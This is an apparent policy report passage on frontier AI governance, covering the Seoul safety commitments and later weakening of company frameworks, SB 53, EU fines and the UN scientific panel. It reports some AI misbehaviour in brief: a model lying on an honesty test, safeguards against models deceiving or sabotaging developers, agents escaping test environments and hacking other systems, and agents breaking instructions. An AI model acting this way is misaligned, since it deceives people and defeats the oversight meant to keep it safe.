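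Liam Byrne, an MP on the committee, asked Burnham whether the labs would accept the principles, and complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its safety work. Burnham replied that people in the labs had told him intervention was needed. That is encouraging, but telling a prime minister that intervention is needed is much easier than letting inspectors publish their findings.

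## The Seoul commitments and what the companies did afterwards

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a document, before the next summit, explaining how it would keep its most powerful models from causing severe harm. The commitments are the most direct test of whether these meetings change what developers do, because anyone could check whether each company published its document on time and then followed it.

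### Eight promises

Ten of the sixteen companies were North American: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, Zhipu AI of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. In February 2025 the UK government added 01.AI and MiniMax of China, and Magic and Nvidia of the United States, to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which brought the total to twenty signatories.

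The copy of the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of a database of AI laws and policies, has eight numbered paragraphs. In short, the companies promised to:

1. Assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, explain how they chose them, and monitor how close their models come.
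3. Explain how they will keep risks below the thresholds, including how they will protect unreleased models from theft.
4. Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. If nothing can bring the risk back down, they will not develop or release the model at all.
5. Keep investing in their ability to do all of this.
6. Assign staff, responsibilities and resources inside the company to make it happen.
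7. Tell the public how they are carrying out the promises, unless this would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, and tell governments more.
8. Explain how, if at all, outsiders help to assess the risks, the company's plan and whether the company is following it.

The words "if at all" mean that a company could keep the last promise by saying that it involves no outsiders. Each company also sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have reached them. The introduction lets companies change their approach as the science develops, so long as they announce the change and give their reasons. The text does not appoint anyone to check on the signatories and sets no penalties.

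It is still remarkable that sixteen companies, several of them fierce competitors, promised in front of governments that there were models they would not build.

### Who published, and when

Three of the sixteen companies had already published what the industry calls a safety framework. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, traces the Seoul text to these three documents, so governments were partly asking companies to promise what the leading ones already did.

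*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) dates every framework that a company had published by September 2026. Anthropic's first appeared in September 2023, OpenAI's that December, and Google DeepMind's four days before the Seoul summit. Naver followed in June 2024 and Magic in July. No other developer published a first framework until February 2025, when Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Cohere did so between the 3rd and the 11th, the closing day of the Paris summit. Nvidia followed on the 17th.

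Six companies are very unlikely to have finished the same kind of document in the same nine days by chance. Some might have published one eventually because European rules were coming, but the Seoul deadline almost certainly explains the timing.

The other eight signatories did not publish a frontier safety policy. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists six of them as having none in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight, three of them Chinese, as having failed to honour the commitment.

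Inflection had a decent excuse, because Microsoft had hired its founders and most of its staff two months before the Seoul summit. Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, had no such excuse. Its promise was due at a summit in its own country, where the government was promoting it as a national success and had little reason to raise the matter. Zhu's count was still twelve companies in September 2026.

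### Three sets of grades

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories nine days after the deadline. It gave Anthropic the best mark, a B-, and gave six companies an F, which was also the number without a framework. It judged that ten of the sixteen had not fully kept the promise and found the risk thresholds vague even at OpenAI and Microsoft.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It was written at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, a central part of what they promised in Seoul. Companies often described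 their limits in terms that can't be measured, such as "severe".

These scores are low partly because the standard is high. SaferAI's own researchers proposed the benchmark, which compares a new industry with ones that have had decades of accidents to learn from. Stelling and colleagues also scored what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do. Their most useful figure is probably 54%, the score a company would get by matching the best of the twelve on each criterion. Most of them could therefore have tripled their scores using only practices that other companies had already adopted.

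The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers company conduct more broadly. Seven outside reviewers graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F. This table combines the reviewers' separate grades for safety frameworks with Zhu's dates.

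| Developer | Signed at Seoul | First framework | Grade for safety framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | September 2023 | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | December 2023 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes (as Google) | May 2024 | C |
| Meta | Yes | February 2025 | C- |
| xAI | Yes | February 2025 (draft) | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Yes | None | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | None | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | None | F |
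| DeepSeek | No | None | F |

The earlier a company first published a framework, the higher its grade. The three that wrote frameworks before Seoul still have the highest grades, which suggests that their own interest in the subject mattered more than the summit. Z.ai and Mistral signed the commitments but did not publish frameworks, and their grades were no better than those of the two companies that never signed.

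The reviewers are hardly neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly and whose customers add their own safety controls. That may excuse some of Mistral's low marks on safety tests, but releasing models openly did not prevent it from publishing the framework it had promised. All three groups of graders put Anthropic first, but they are all critics of the industry and read many of the same documents.

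### Changing the promises

The Seoul text allows companies to revise their approach if they explain the revision publicly. Zhu tested whether companies give these explanations by tracing 710 commitments through pairs of successive versions of seven companies' frameworks. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, how strictly it bound the company, or what would happen when a model crossed a threshold. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's changelog or announcement would have learned of each material change.

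Where a company had published some account of how it revised its commitments, 64% of the material changes were missing from it or described only vaguely, and 30% were missing altogether. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the improvements.

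The exact percentages depend on many small judgements. An AI model did the first round of coding, Zhu settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the documents independently. Counting by section of a document instead of by commitment lowers the 64% to 49%. But the finding about direction held in every check Zhu ran, and some individual cases don't depend on the percentages. xAI revised its framework four times without publishing an explanation, which looks like a plain breach of the Seoul text.

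Meta replaced its framework in March 2025 with an edited file under the same version number. The original covered models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, and the new file dropped the words "match or". The Seoul commitments define frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced, so Meta's new framework covered fewer models than the commitments it had signed.

The most important changes concern promises to halt development. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to stop on their own if a model approaches a danger threshold. Anthropic's case is the best documented. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, turned several firm commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone.

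Anthropic had serious reasons for changing its policy. Gallagher's essay for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy. Karnofsky said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a finding of danger would have forced a ruinous delay while competitors kept building. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while rivals were "blazing ahead".

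But the commitment was meant to be shared, and OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all promised in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they could not control. If Anthropic had expected them to keep that promise, it would have had much less to fear from keeping its own. Anthropic's leaders were well placed to judge their rivals' promises, and they evidently gave them very little weight.

### Models released anyway

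xAI's framework of August 2025 contained something rare, a number. The company would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, it released a coding model a week later that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI's answer was that the limit did not apply to a model meant for programming, although a programming model may act on its own more than a chatbot does. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

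Zhu records that in June 2026 xAI replaced the number with a general statement about whether "systemic risk" is acceptable. The term comes from the EU's AI Act, so the company may have been revising its framework for European regulators. Unlike the number, the new statement does not set a limit that outsiders can check.

The complaint against Google is about missing information. Google's framework promises a new evaluation when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked for the new risk evaluation, Google replied that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluation applied. It later added that it had done further safety checks. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1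 Pro with its own safety document. Gallagher infers that customers had been using the new model all along. The suspicion is reasonable, but it rests on timing and test scores, and Google may well have done the checks without publishing them.

Disputes like this are hard to settle because no independent body judges whether companies have kept the Seoul commitments. The company that wrote the framework also interprets it, and the Midas Project can ask questions but has no access to internal documents.

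### The safety institutes

The summits also produced some institutions. In 2023 Britain put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI, and at Bletchley it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind. Ritchie and colleagues report that this funding was far more than the United States or the EU gave their equivalents. According to Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown*, ten countries and the EU then agreed in Seoul to link these bodies in an international network.

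The British institute can test a model only if the developer lets it. Four developers agreed at Bletchley to give access before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had not, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Ritchie and colleagues quote a much more positive view from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said he would have expected a government testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong", but that it started large-scale tests as soon as Anthropic gave it a model.

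Neither leading institute still has "safety" in its name. Three days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and directed it towards threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British change was smaller than it looked, since the institute still studies loss of control and wrote to Burnham about it.

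The AI safety institutes are probably the most useful result of the summits. Governments now employ people who can examine a frontier model and understand what they find, which hardly any government did in 2022. But an institute that relies on companies inviting it to test their models has to stay on good terms with them, and it cannot stop a release.

### When the frameworks became law

California went further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act requires a framework too, and allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident.

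The EU reached a similar result through law. Its AI Act obliges the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage severe risks. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to keep a safety framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. By the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral had signed the code. xAI had signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta had refused. Mistral, which never published the framework it promised in Seoul, has therefore agreed to give one to the AI Office.

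The first dispute over SB 53 came within six weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards at that level, to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. The Midas Project alleged that the safeguards were missing. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI did not think this model could, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure that.

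OpenAI's reading is possible, but the company announced it in the same report that launched the model, when that reading was convenient. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, though the office would not say whether it was investigating. Even so, the dispute had become a legal one, and a company that misleads the public about following its framework now risks a financial penalty as well as a bad grade.

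The law may also have encouraged companies to promise less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Gallagher calls the framework much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards for them. Zhu's view is more mixed. The framework promises an itemised list of changes, which SB 53 does not require, but Anthropic has withdrawn the earlier versions, so nobody can check the list against them.

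### Did the pledges get in the way?

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that criticises the power of technology companies, criticised the Seoul commitments in an essay published a month before the New Delhi summit. It argued that at a time when the industry needs enforceable rules, "the legitimation of voluntary regimes can create the illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before. It also said that the commitments cover only future dangers from the most advanced models and neglect AI's present effects on work, competition and children. The institute questioned whether campaigners should attend the summits at all, since it thought they had more chance of success in national and local fights.

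Later events strengthen the case. In the spring of 2024 governments were worried about AI and had a rare opportunity to act. The companies received credit on the day they signed, and the eight that broke the promise faced no consequences. When legislators did act, they built their laws around documents the companies had written. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 amounts to adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. On this account, the pledges did harm by leading to weaker laws, since a legislature starting from scratch might have set minimum standards for everyone.

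*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares ways of governing AI, supports part of this. It rates the labs' voluntary commitments, including Seoul's, as the weakest institutional design in its sample, because officials and executives negotiated them without public debate and because competition weakens them. The retreat from the pause pledges fits that description well.

Defenders of the commitments did not claim they would be enough. Yoshua Bengio welcomed them at Seoul but told Tech Monitor that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. Belfield (2024) explained the reasoning a few months later in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. International rules for nuclear energy took decades to build, and Belfield expected that each early step in AI would create pressure to close loopholes and deal with free-riding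 countries or companies.

Before Seoul, three companies had safety frameworks, and a year later twelve did. A legislator could then require one without being told it was impossible. Companies that had already written one also had a reason to want their rivals held to the same requirement, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Gallagher, a severe critic of the law, concedes that nothing would have passed unless it built on the industry's existing approach. The policy analyst Dean Ball considers the law's lack of detail a strength, because the technology changes too fast for officials to write good technical standards.

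What lawmakers said at the time helps somewhat in choosing between these accounts. In the findings of SB 53, quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules and cases, California's legislature said that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as best practice, but that not all developers were reporting consistently and fully enough to protect the public. It concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. The legislature used the companies' uneven record as the argument for a law, almost exactly as Belfield predicted.

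But California had considered a tougher law first. In September 2024, four months after Seoul, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. His main objection was that it covered only the largest models, regardless of how they were used. He also noted in his veto message that the US AI Safety Institute, created in the same wave of government activity as the Bletchley summit, was already developing guidance on national security risks. The institute's work was thus one of several reasons he gave for not signing, though the heavy lobbying against the bill would have happened without any summit. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires neither audits nor a way to shut a model down.

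The British record is more ambiguous. Shortly before Bletchley, Sunak said that companies should not be "marking their own homework", but in the same speech declined to "rush to regulate". He said the government did not yet understand the technology well enough to write laws about it, a reason he could have given without a summit. The day the companies signed in Seoul, Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments. The ministry's reply began by saying that the agreements "speak for themselves". This is a small example of voluntary commitments displacing regulation, though it came only from a press office.

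Within weeks of the Seoul summit, the Labour Party promised binding rules in its election manifesto, so the pledges had not satisfied the party that was about to govern. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that Labour then held back on legislation partly because it feared losing foreign, especially American, investment. If they are right, concerns about investment would have stopped the bill even without the Seoul summit.

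The EU is the hardest case for both sides. Its parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, before the Seoul summit, so the commitments cannot have helped bring about the Act. The summits did not stop it either, though the Europeans attended them. Seoul may have influenced the code of practice, which was still in draft when the frameworks of February 2025 came out. Comparing successive drafts of the code with the Seoul text would show how much the drafters borrowed.

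The evidence favours the defenders on whether there would be laws and the critics on what those laws contain. California made the promise to publish a legal duty, but not the promise to stop. A company in California has to hold back a dangerous model only if its own framework says so, and the companies have been removing that requirement from their frameworks.

The firmest action against a frontier model so far relied on export controls, a power that existed long before the summits, rather than on any pledge. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department cited national security in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its public release.

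### An American accord and European fines

Six companies made the latest set of promises in the United States on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

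All six, counting xAI for SpaceX, had signed the Seoul commitments, so they have a track record on deadlines. Each published a framework by the agreed date or within about a week of it, and several later weakened theirs. They will probably hire the auditors on time as well. The auditors' access and their freedom to publish findings matter more. The companies are due to appoint them a month before the standards exist, which leaves plenty of room for an audit too weak for any company to fail.

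| Instrument | What a developer has to do | Who can enforce it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Nobody | None |
| SB 53, 2026 | Publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| White House accord, 2026 | Form a safety team and hire an outside auditor | Nobody, in law | None |
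| EU AI Act, with fines since August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Unlike the Seoul commitments, the accord gives outside auditors a role inside the company. SB 1047 would have made that compulsory. Gallagher reports that the administration behind the accord asked Congress in March 2026 to override state AI laws without proposing federal requirements for safety frameworks. If officials now cite the accord as a reason to override SB 53, there will be public evidence that a voluntary promise displaced a binding law. If Congress instead requires the auditors by law, Belfield's side will have the better example.

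The European fines are much larger than California's. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, a 3% fine is $1.5 billion. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their sale since 2 August. A company that refuses to sign the code of practice, as Meta did, can still be fined, because the fines enforce the Act rather than the code.

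The Commission may use these powers soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think that the Act's exemption for research prevents the Commission from regulating such tests, so the first big case may depend on whether the law covers a model that the developer has not yet released.

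## The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI

In August 2025 the United Nations' member states agreed to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, a group of scientists who assess the evidence about AI, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting where governments discuss that evidence with companies, researchers and campaigners. Unlike the European Commission, the UN cannot fine an AI company or inspect its models. According to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel, the ideas for the panel and the meeting came from an advisory group that the Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened in 2023.

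### Forty members from 2,600 applicants

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created both bodies, required Guterres to hold an open call with published criteria and then recommend 40 people for the panel. He was to seek expertise in AI and related fields and a mix of disciplines, regions and sexes. He had to give governments' nominations "due consideration", but no country was guaranteed a seat. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff were ineligible. Every candidate had to disclose conflicts of interest.

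More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies reviewed the applicants: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. On 4 February 2026, Guterres proposed 19 women and 21 men from all five of the UN's regional groups. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* reports that he hoped they would help the world separate "science from slop".

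The General Assembly accepted the list as a whole, so Guterres and the three reviewing bodies had the most influence over who joined the panel. The FAQ repeats the official criteria without explaining how the reviewers weighed them, which matters because only about one applicant in 65 was selected.

The panel's regional balance depends on counting members by nationality rather than by where they work. According to the United Nations' *Panel Members* page, eight of the 40 members teach at American universities, although only two are listed as Americans. Four of the eight African members are professors in Europe or North America. Computer science has long drawn people to a few rich universities, and a Senegalese scientist at Princeton may well understand both places better than most. But nationality is an imperfect guide to whether a member knows, for example, how a health ministry in Dakar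 uses AI.

The Assembly appointed the panel on 12 February, by 117 votes to 2. It would probably have done so without a vote if the United States had not asked for one. The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. The Inquirer reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

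Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank, Russia's largest state-owned bank.

The United States voted against the panel before it had met. That vote matters far more than its effect on the margin, because the US government is best placed to regulate the leading developers. By the panel's later figures, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%.

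### Credibility with scientists and acceptance by governments

Tony Oweke used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. Three weeks before the panel's first report, he argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that its main difficulty is having to satisfy both governments and scientists. Governments accept an assessment if its writers respond to their priorities and understand conditions in different countries. Scientists accept it if the method is rigorous and the writers are free to report things that governments dislike. If governments interfere too much, scientists stop believing the result, but governments that have no part in it can easily ignore it.

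Oweke compares the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES. Governments help set the questions for both bodies, review the drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while experts assess the evidence and write the reports. The process is slow, with an IPCC cycle taking six or seven years and an IPBES assessment about three. Climate politics has also made the IPCC's approval sessions harder.

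The AI panel must report every year, and no government approves its text. Oweke recounts that developing countries wanted a modest channel for governments to guide the panel's administration, and a bigger say in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any such channel. The negotiators could not agree on detailed working rules, so they passed a vague resolution and left the panel to write the rules itself. At the vote in February, the British representative urged the new members to agree on how they would handle evidence and disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

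Oweke negotiated for the side that wanted more government involvement, so his worry about too little is unsurprising, but his argument is still good. A government that has approved a summary finds it harder to disown the science, and only the AI panel's own members have approved its findings. But approval binds governments only loosely. In January 2026 the United States announced that it was leaving both the IPCC and IPBES. A panel that took six years to assess AI would also be describing systems no longer in use.

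The negotiators did agree that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. Oweke doubts that it can be, because four of its 40 members work mainly for big American ones. The UN lists them as employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. They know things about how companies build AI that a professor may not, and they cannot outvote the other 36 members. The resolution requires members to disclose their interests continually, but it doesn't require the UN to publish what they disclose. It does require donors' contributions to be public, so anyone can see that Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund paid for much of the work.

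### The report that came out of Bletchley

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the Bletchley summit and already gave governments a scientific assessment of AI when the UN created its panel. Bengio's team published an interim edition in 2024 and a full one in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second full edition.

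Britain picked the chair. The writers work under him, and no assembly votes on them. The 2026 edition names 33 writers, nearly all of them at universities, think tanks and research groups in Europe or North America. One exception is Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing. Lucia Velasco, the researcher who argued for keeping the AI summits narrow, is also one of the writers. None of the 33 lists an AI developer as an employer, although Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among 18 companies that reviewed a draft.

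Governments and international organisations nominate experts to an advisory panel, which gives technical feedback on drafts but has no control over the text. The 32 nominating countries and organisations include China, the European Union and the UN, but not the United States.

| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the authors | Guterres proposed 40 and the General Assembly appointed them | Britain chose the chair, and the writers work under him |
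| What governments do | Nominate candidates and vote on the list | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts |
| Company employees | Some are members | Some review drafts |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI |
| Who provides the staff | UN offices | UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Quebec research institute |

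The UN panel says it fills a gap "that no existing body currently addresses". This understates the role of the Safety Report, which was already appearing every year with advisers from more than 30 countries and organisations. The panel's advantages over the report are its broader subject and its connection to a body in which every country has a vote.

The 2025 Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects from the 2026 edition before the UN panel had met, partly so that their report would complement the panel's. As a result, an official deciding how to test a frontier model will get more from the Safety Report, while one who wants to know whether AI works in Tigrinya, or how it affects children, will learn more from the UN's.

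Both reports are meant for policymakers, but it is hard to tell how many use them. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 Safety Report, but neither mentioned any decision that an earlier edition had changed. The clearest evidence that anyone relied on the report is that the UN panel cited it several times.

### From the Turing Award to the UN

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected as co-chairs Bengio, a Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

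Bengio's career shows how standing gained in one venue can help someone gain it in another. He made his reputation with research on neural networks, which won him the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Britain then put him in charge of the Safety Report, so he spent two years working with governments' advisers and presenting findings at summits. When the UN panel needed a leader, he was one of very few people who had already done almost the same job. Four months later the panel presented its work to ministers in Geneva.

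It is less clear which of these credentials counted. The UN's two introductions of Bengio mention the Turing Award, his research institute and his non-profit, LawZero, and one calls him the world's most cited computer scientist, but neither mentions the Safety Report. An award is easier to explain to a general audience, and the UN may not have wanted to draw attention to a report that covers some of the same ground. The experts who elected him could judge his research for themselves and would have known about the Safety Report. The simplest explanation is that he was already famous for the award when the report made him the obvious candidate.

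His institute, Mila, also benefits. It provides some of the Safety Report's staff, and when the UN report came out, Mila presented its founder's role as evidence of its commitment to science in the public interest.

Bengio's rise does not mean that the same people wrote both reports. Comparing the UN's list with the contributors to the 2026 Safety Report gives four names in common:

- Bengio chaired one and co-chairs the other.
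- Teresa Ludermir of the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil was a senior adviser to the Safety Report.
- Bernhard Schölkopf, a German machine-learning researcher, was also a senior adviser.
- Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras appears among the contributors in its citation.

None of the other 39 panel members is among the 33 writers of the 2026 edition. Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon University helped write the January 2025 edition. Counting her, five of the 40 panel members contributed to at least one of the two full editions, and only Bengio and Heidari did more than advise.

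That small overlap counts against the idea that one circle of experts runs everything. The two reports have more ideas than people in common. Bengio and colleagues organise the Safety Report around an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave society exposed. The UN panel adopted the phrase, citing the Safety Report, and used it in its summary. A minister who reads both may think that two independent bodies reached the same conclusion, but the panel borrowed it from the Safety Report, and Bengio led both. The panel's summary also leaves out the warning about acting too early, which gives governments a stronger reason to hurry.

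### The preliminary report

The panel published its findings on 1 July 2026, after one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers seven areas, including the economy, science, human rights and child safety, and cites 386 references. The members endorse it as a "broad consensus", which does not require every member to agree with every point.

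The panel found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. It said that science cannot guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of agents breaking them is growing. Bengio went a little further in a statement carried by Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), saying that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI "will not cause catastrophic harm". The panel also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

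The panel's members counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, including laws, technical standards and voluntary commitments by developers, and found that people rarely measure whether these instruments work. That finding is just as uncomfortable for the people who commissioned the report. The panel plans a separate brief on the question, which would be more useful than another declaration, particularly if it covers the summits' own commitments.

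An annual report on AI goes out of date quickly. The panel wrote that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling every four to seven months. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The panel has begun publishing shorter briefs between reports, although Oweke points out that these get less scrutiny.

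The report's passage on forums for talks between developers, governments and scientists deserves more suspicion than the rest. It calls the existing forums "partial and ad hoc" and describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option". That may be right, but it is very close to a recommendation, and the panel's job is to inform policy without recommending any. The UN also stands to gain from such a platform. The negotiators wanted to limit the UN to administrative help, but the head of its digital office coordinates the secretariat, three people from its university helped with drafting, and nine UN officials served as rapporteurs, though the drafters answered to the panel on content.

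### Where the developers went

Eryk Salvaggio (2026) objects to the panel's definition of AI. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* traces the wording through earlier official definitions and finds that the people who build the systems gradually disappear from it.

| Definition | Whose objectives the system pursues | Does it mention design? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined" | Yes |
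| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | No |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit" | Yes |
| UN panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | No |

The panel says AI systems "perceive, learn and act", and learn "from experience represented by data". Salvaggio thinks this makes AI sound like a creature with a life of its own, and that regulators who start from that picture will ask what the system might do and forget to ask who built it that way and why. He blames the description on Bengio's concern with AI escaping human control, and argues that such warnings advertise the power of the companies' products.

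The comparison is useful and the change is real, but it is much less clear that the definition will have the effect Salvaggio fears. The 2023 version had already dropped "human-defined", more than two years before Bengio became a co-chair at the UN, and machine-learning textbooks have long used "experience" as a technical term for data. The EU's law also leaves human-defined objectives out of its definition but still puts heavy duties on developers, because it separately defines the "provider" of a system and says what a provider must do. As Salvaggio acknowledges, the panel wrote that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm in the online information environment.

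The risk is greater in countries that have no AI law and might copy the panel's wording into their first one. In its next report, the panel could easily include a sentence on who designs, trains and sells these systems.

### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside the AI for Good summit, an annual event run by the ITU. Any government could take part. Companies, universities and campaign groups had to apply to speak, and the United Nations asked them to put forward a senior representative, which favours organisations large enough to have one. The ambassadors who chaired the meeting, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, consulted governments and other groups for six months before it.

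The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave the scientific panel an hour to present its report to the full meeting. Governments then had two hours for their high-level session, and everyone else had one hour. More than 30 panel members planned to attend, according to a United Nations press release.

Attendance figures for the Global Dialogue differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 other organisations. Another count is over 4,200, but it may include people who registered and did not attend. Far more countries took part than have signed any of the AI summits' declarations.

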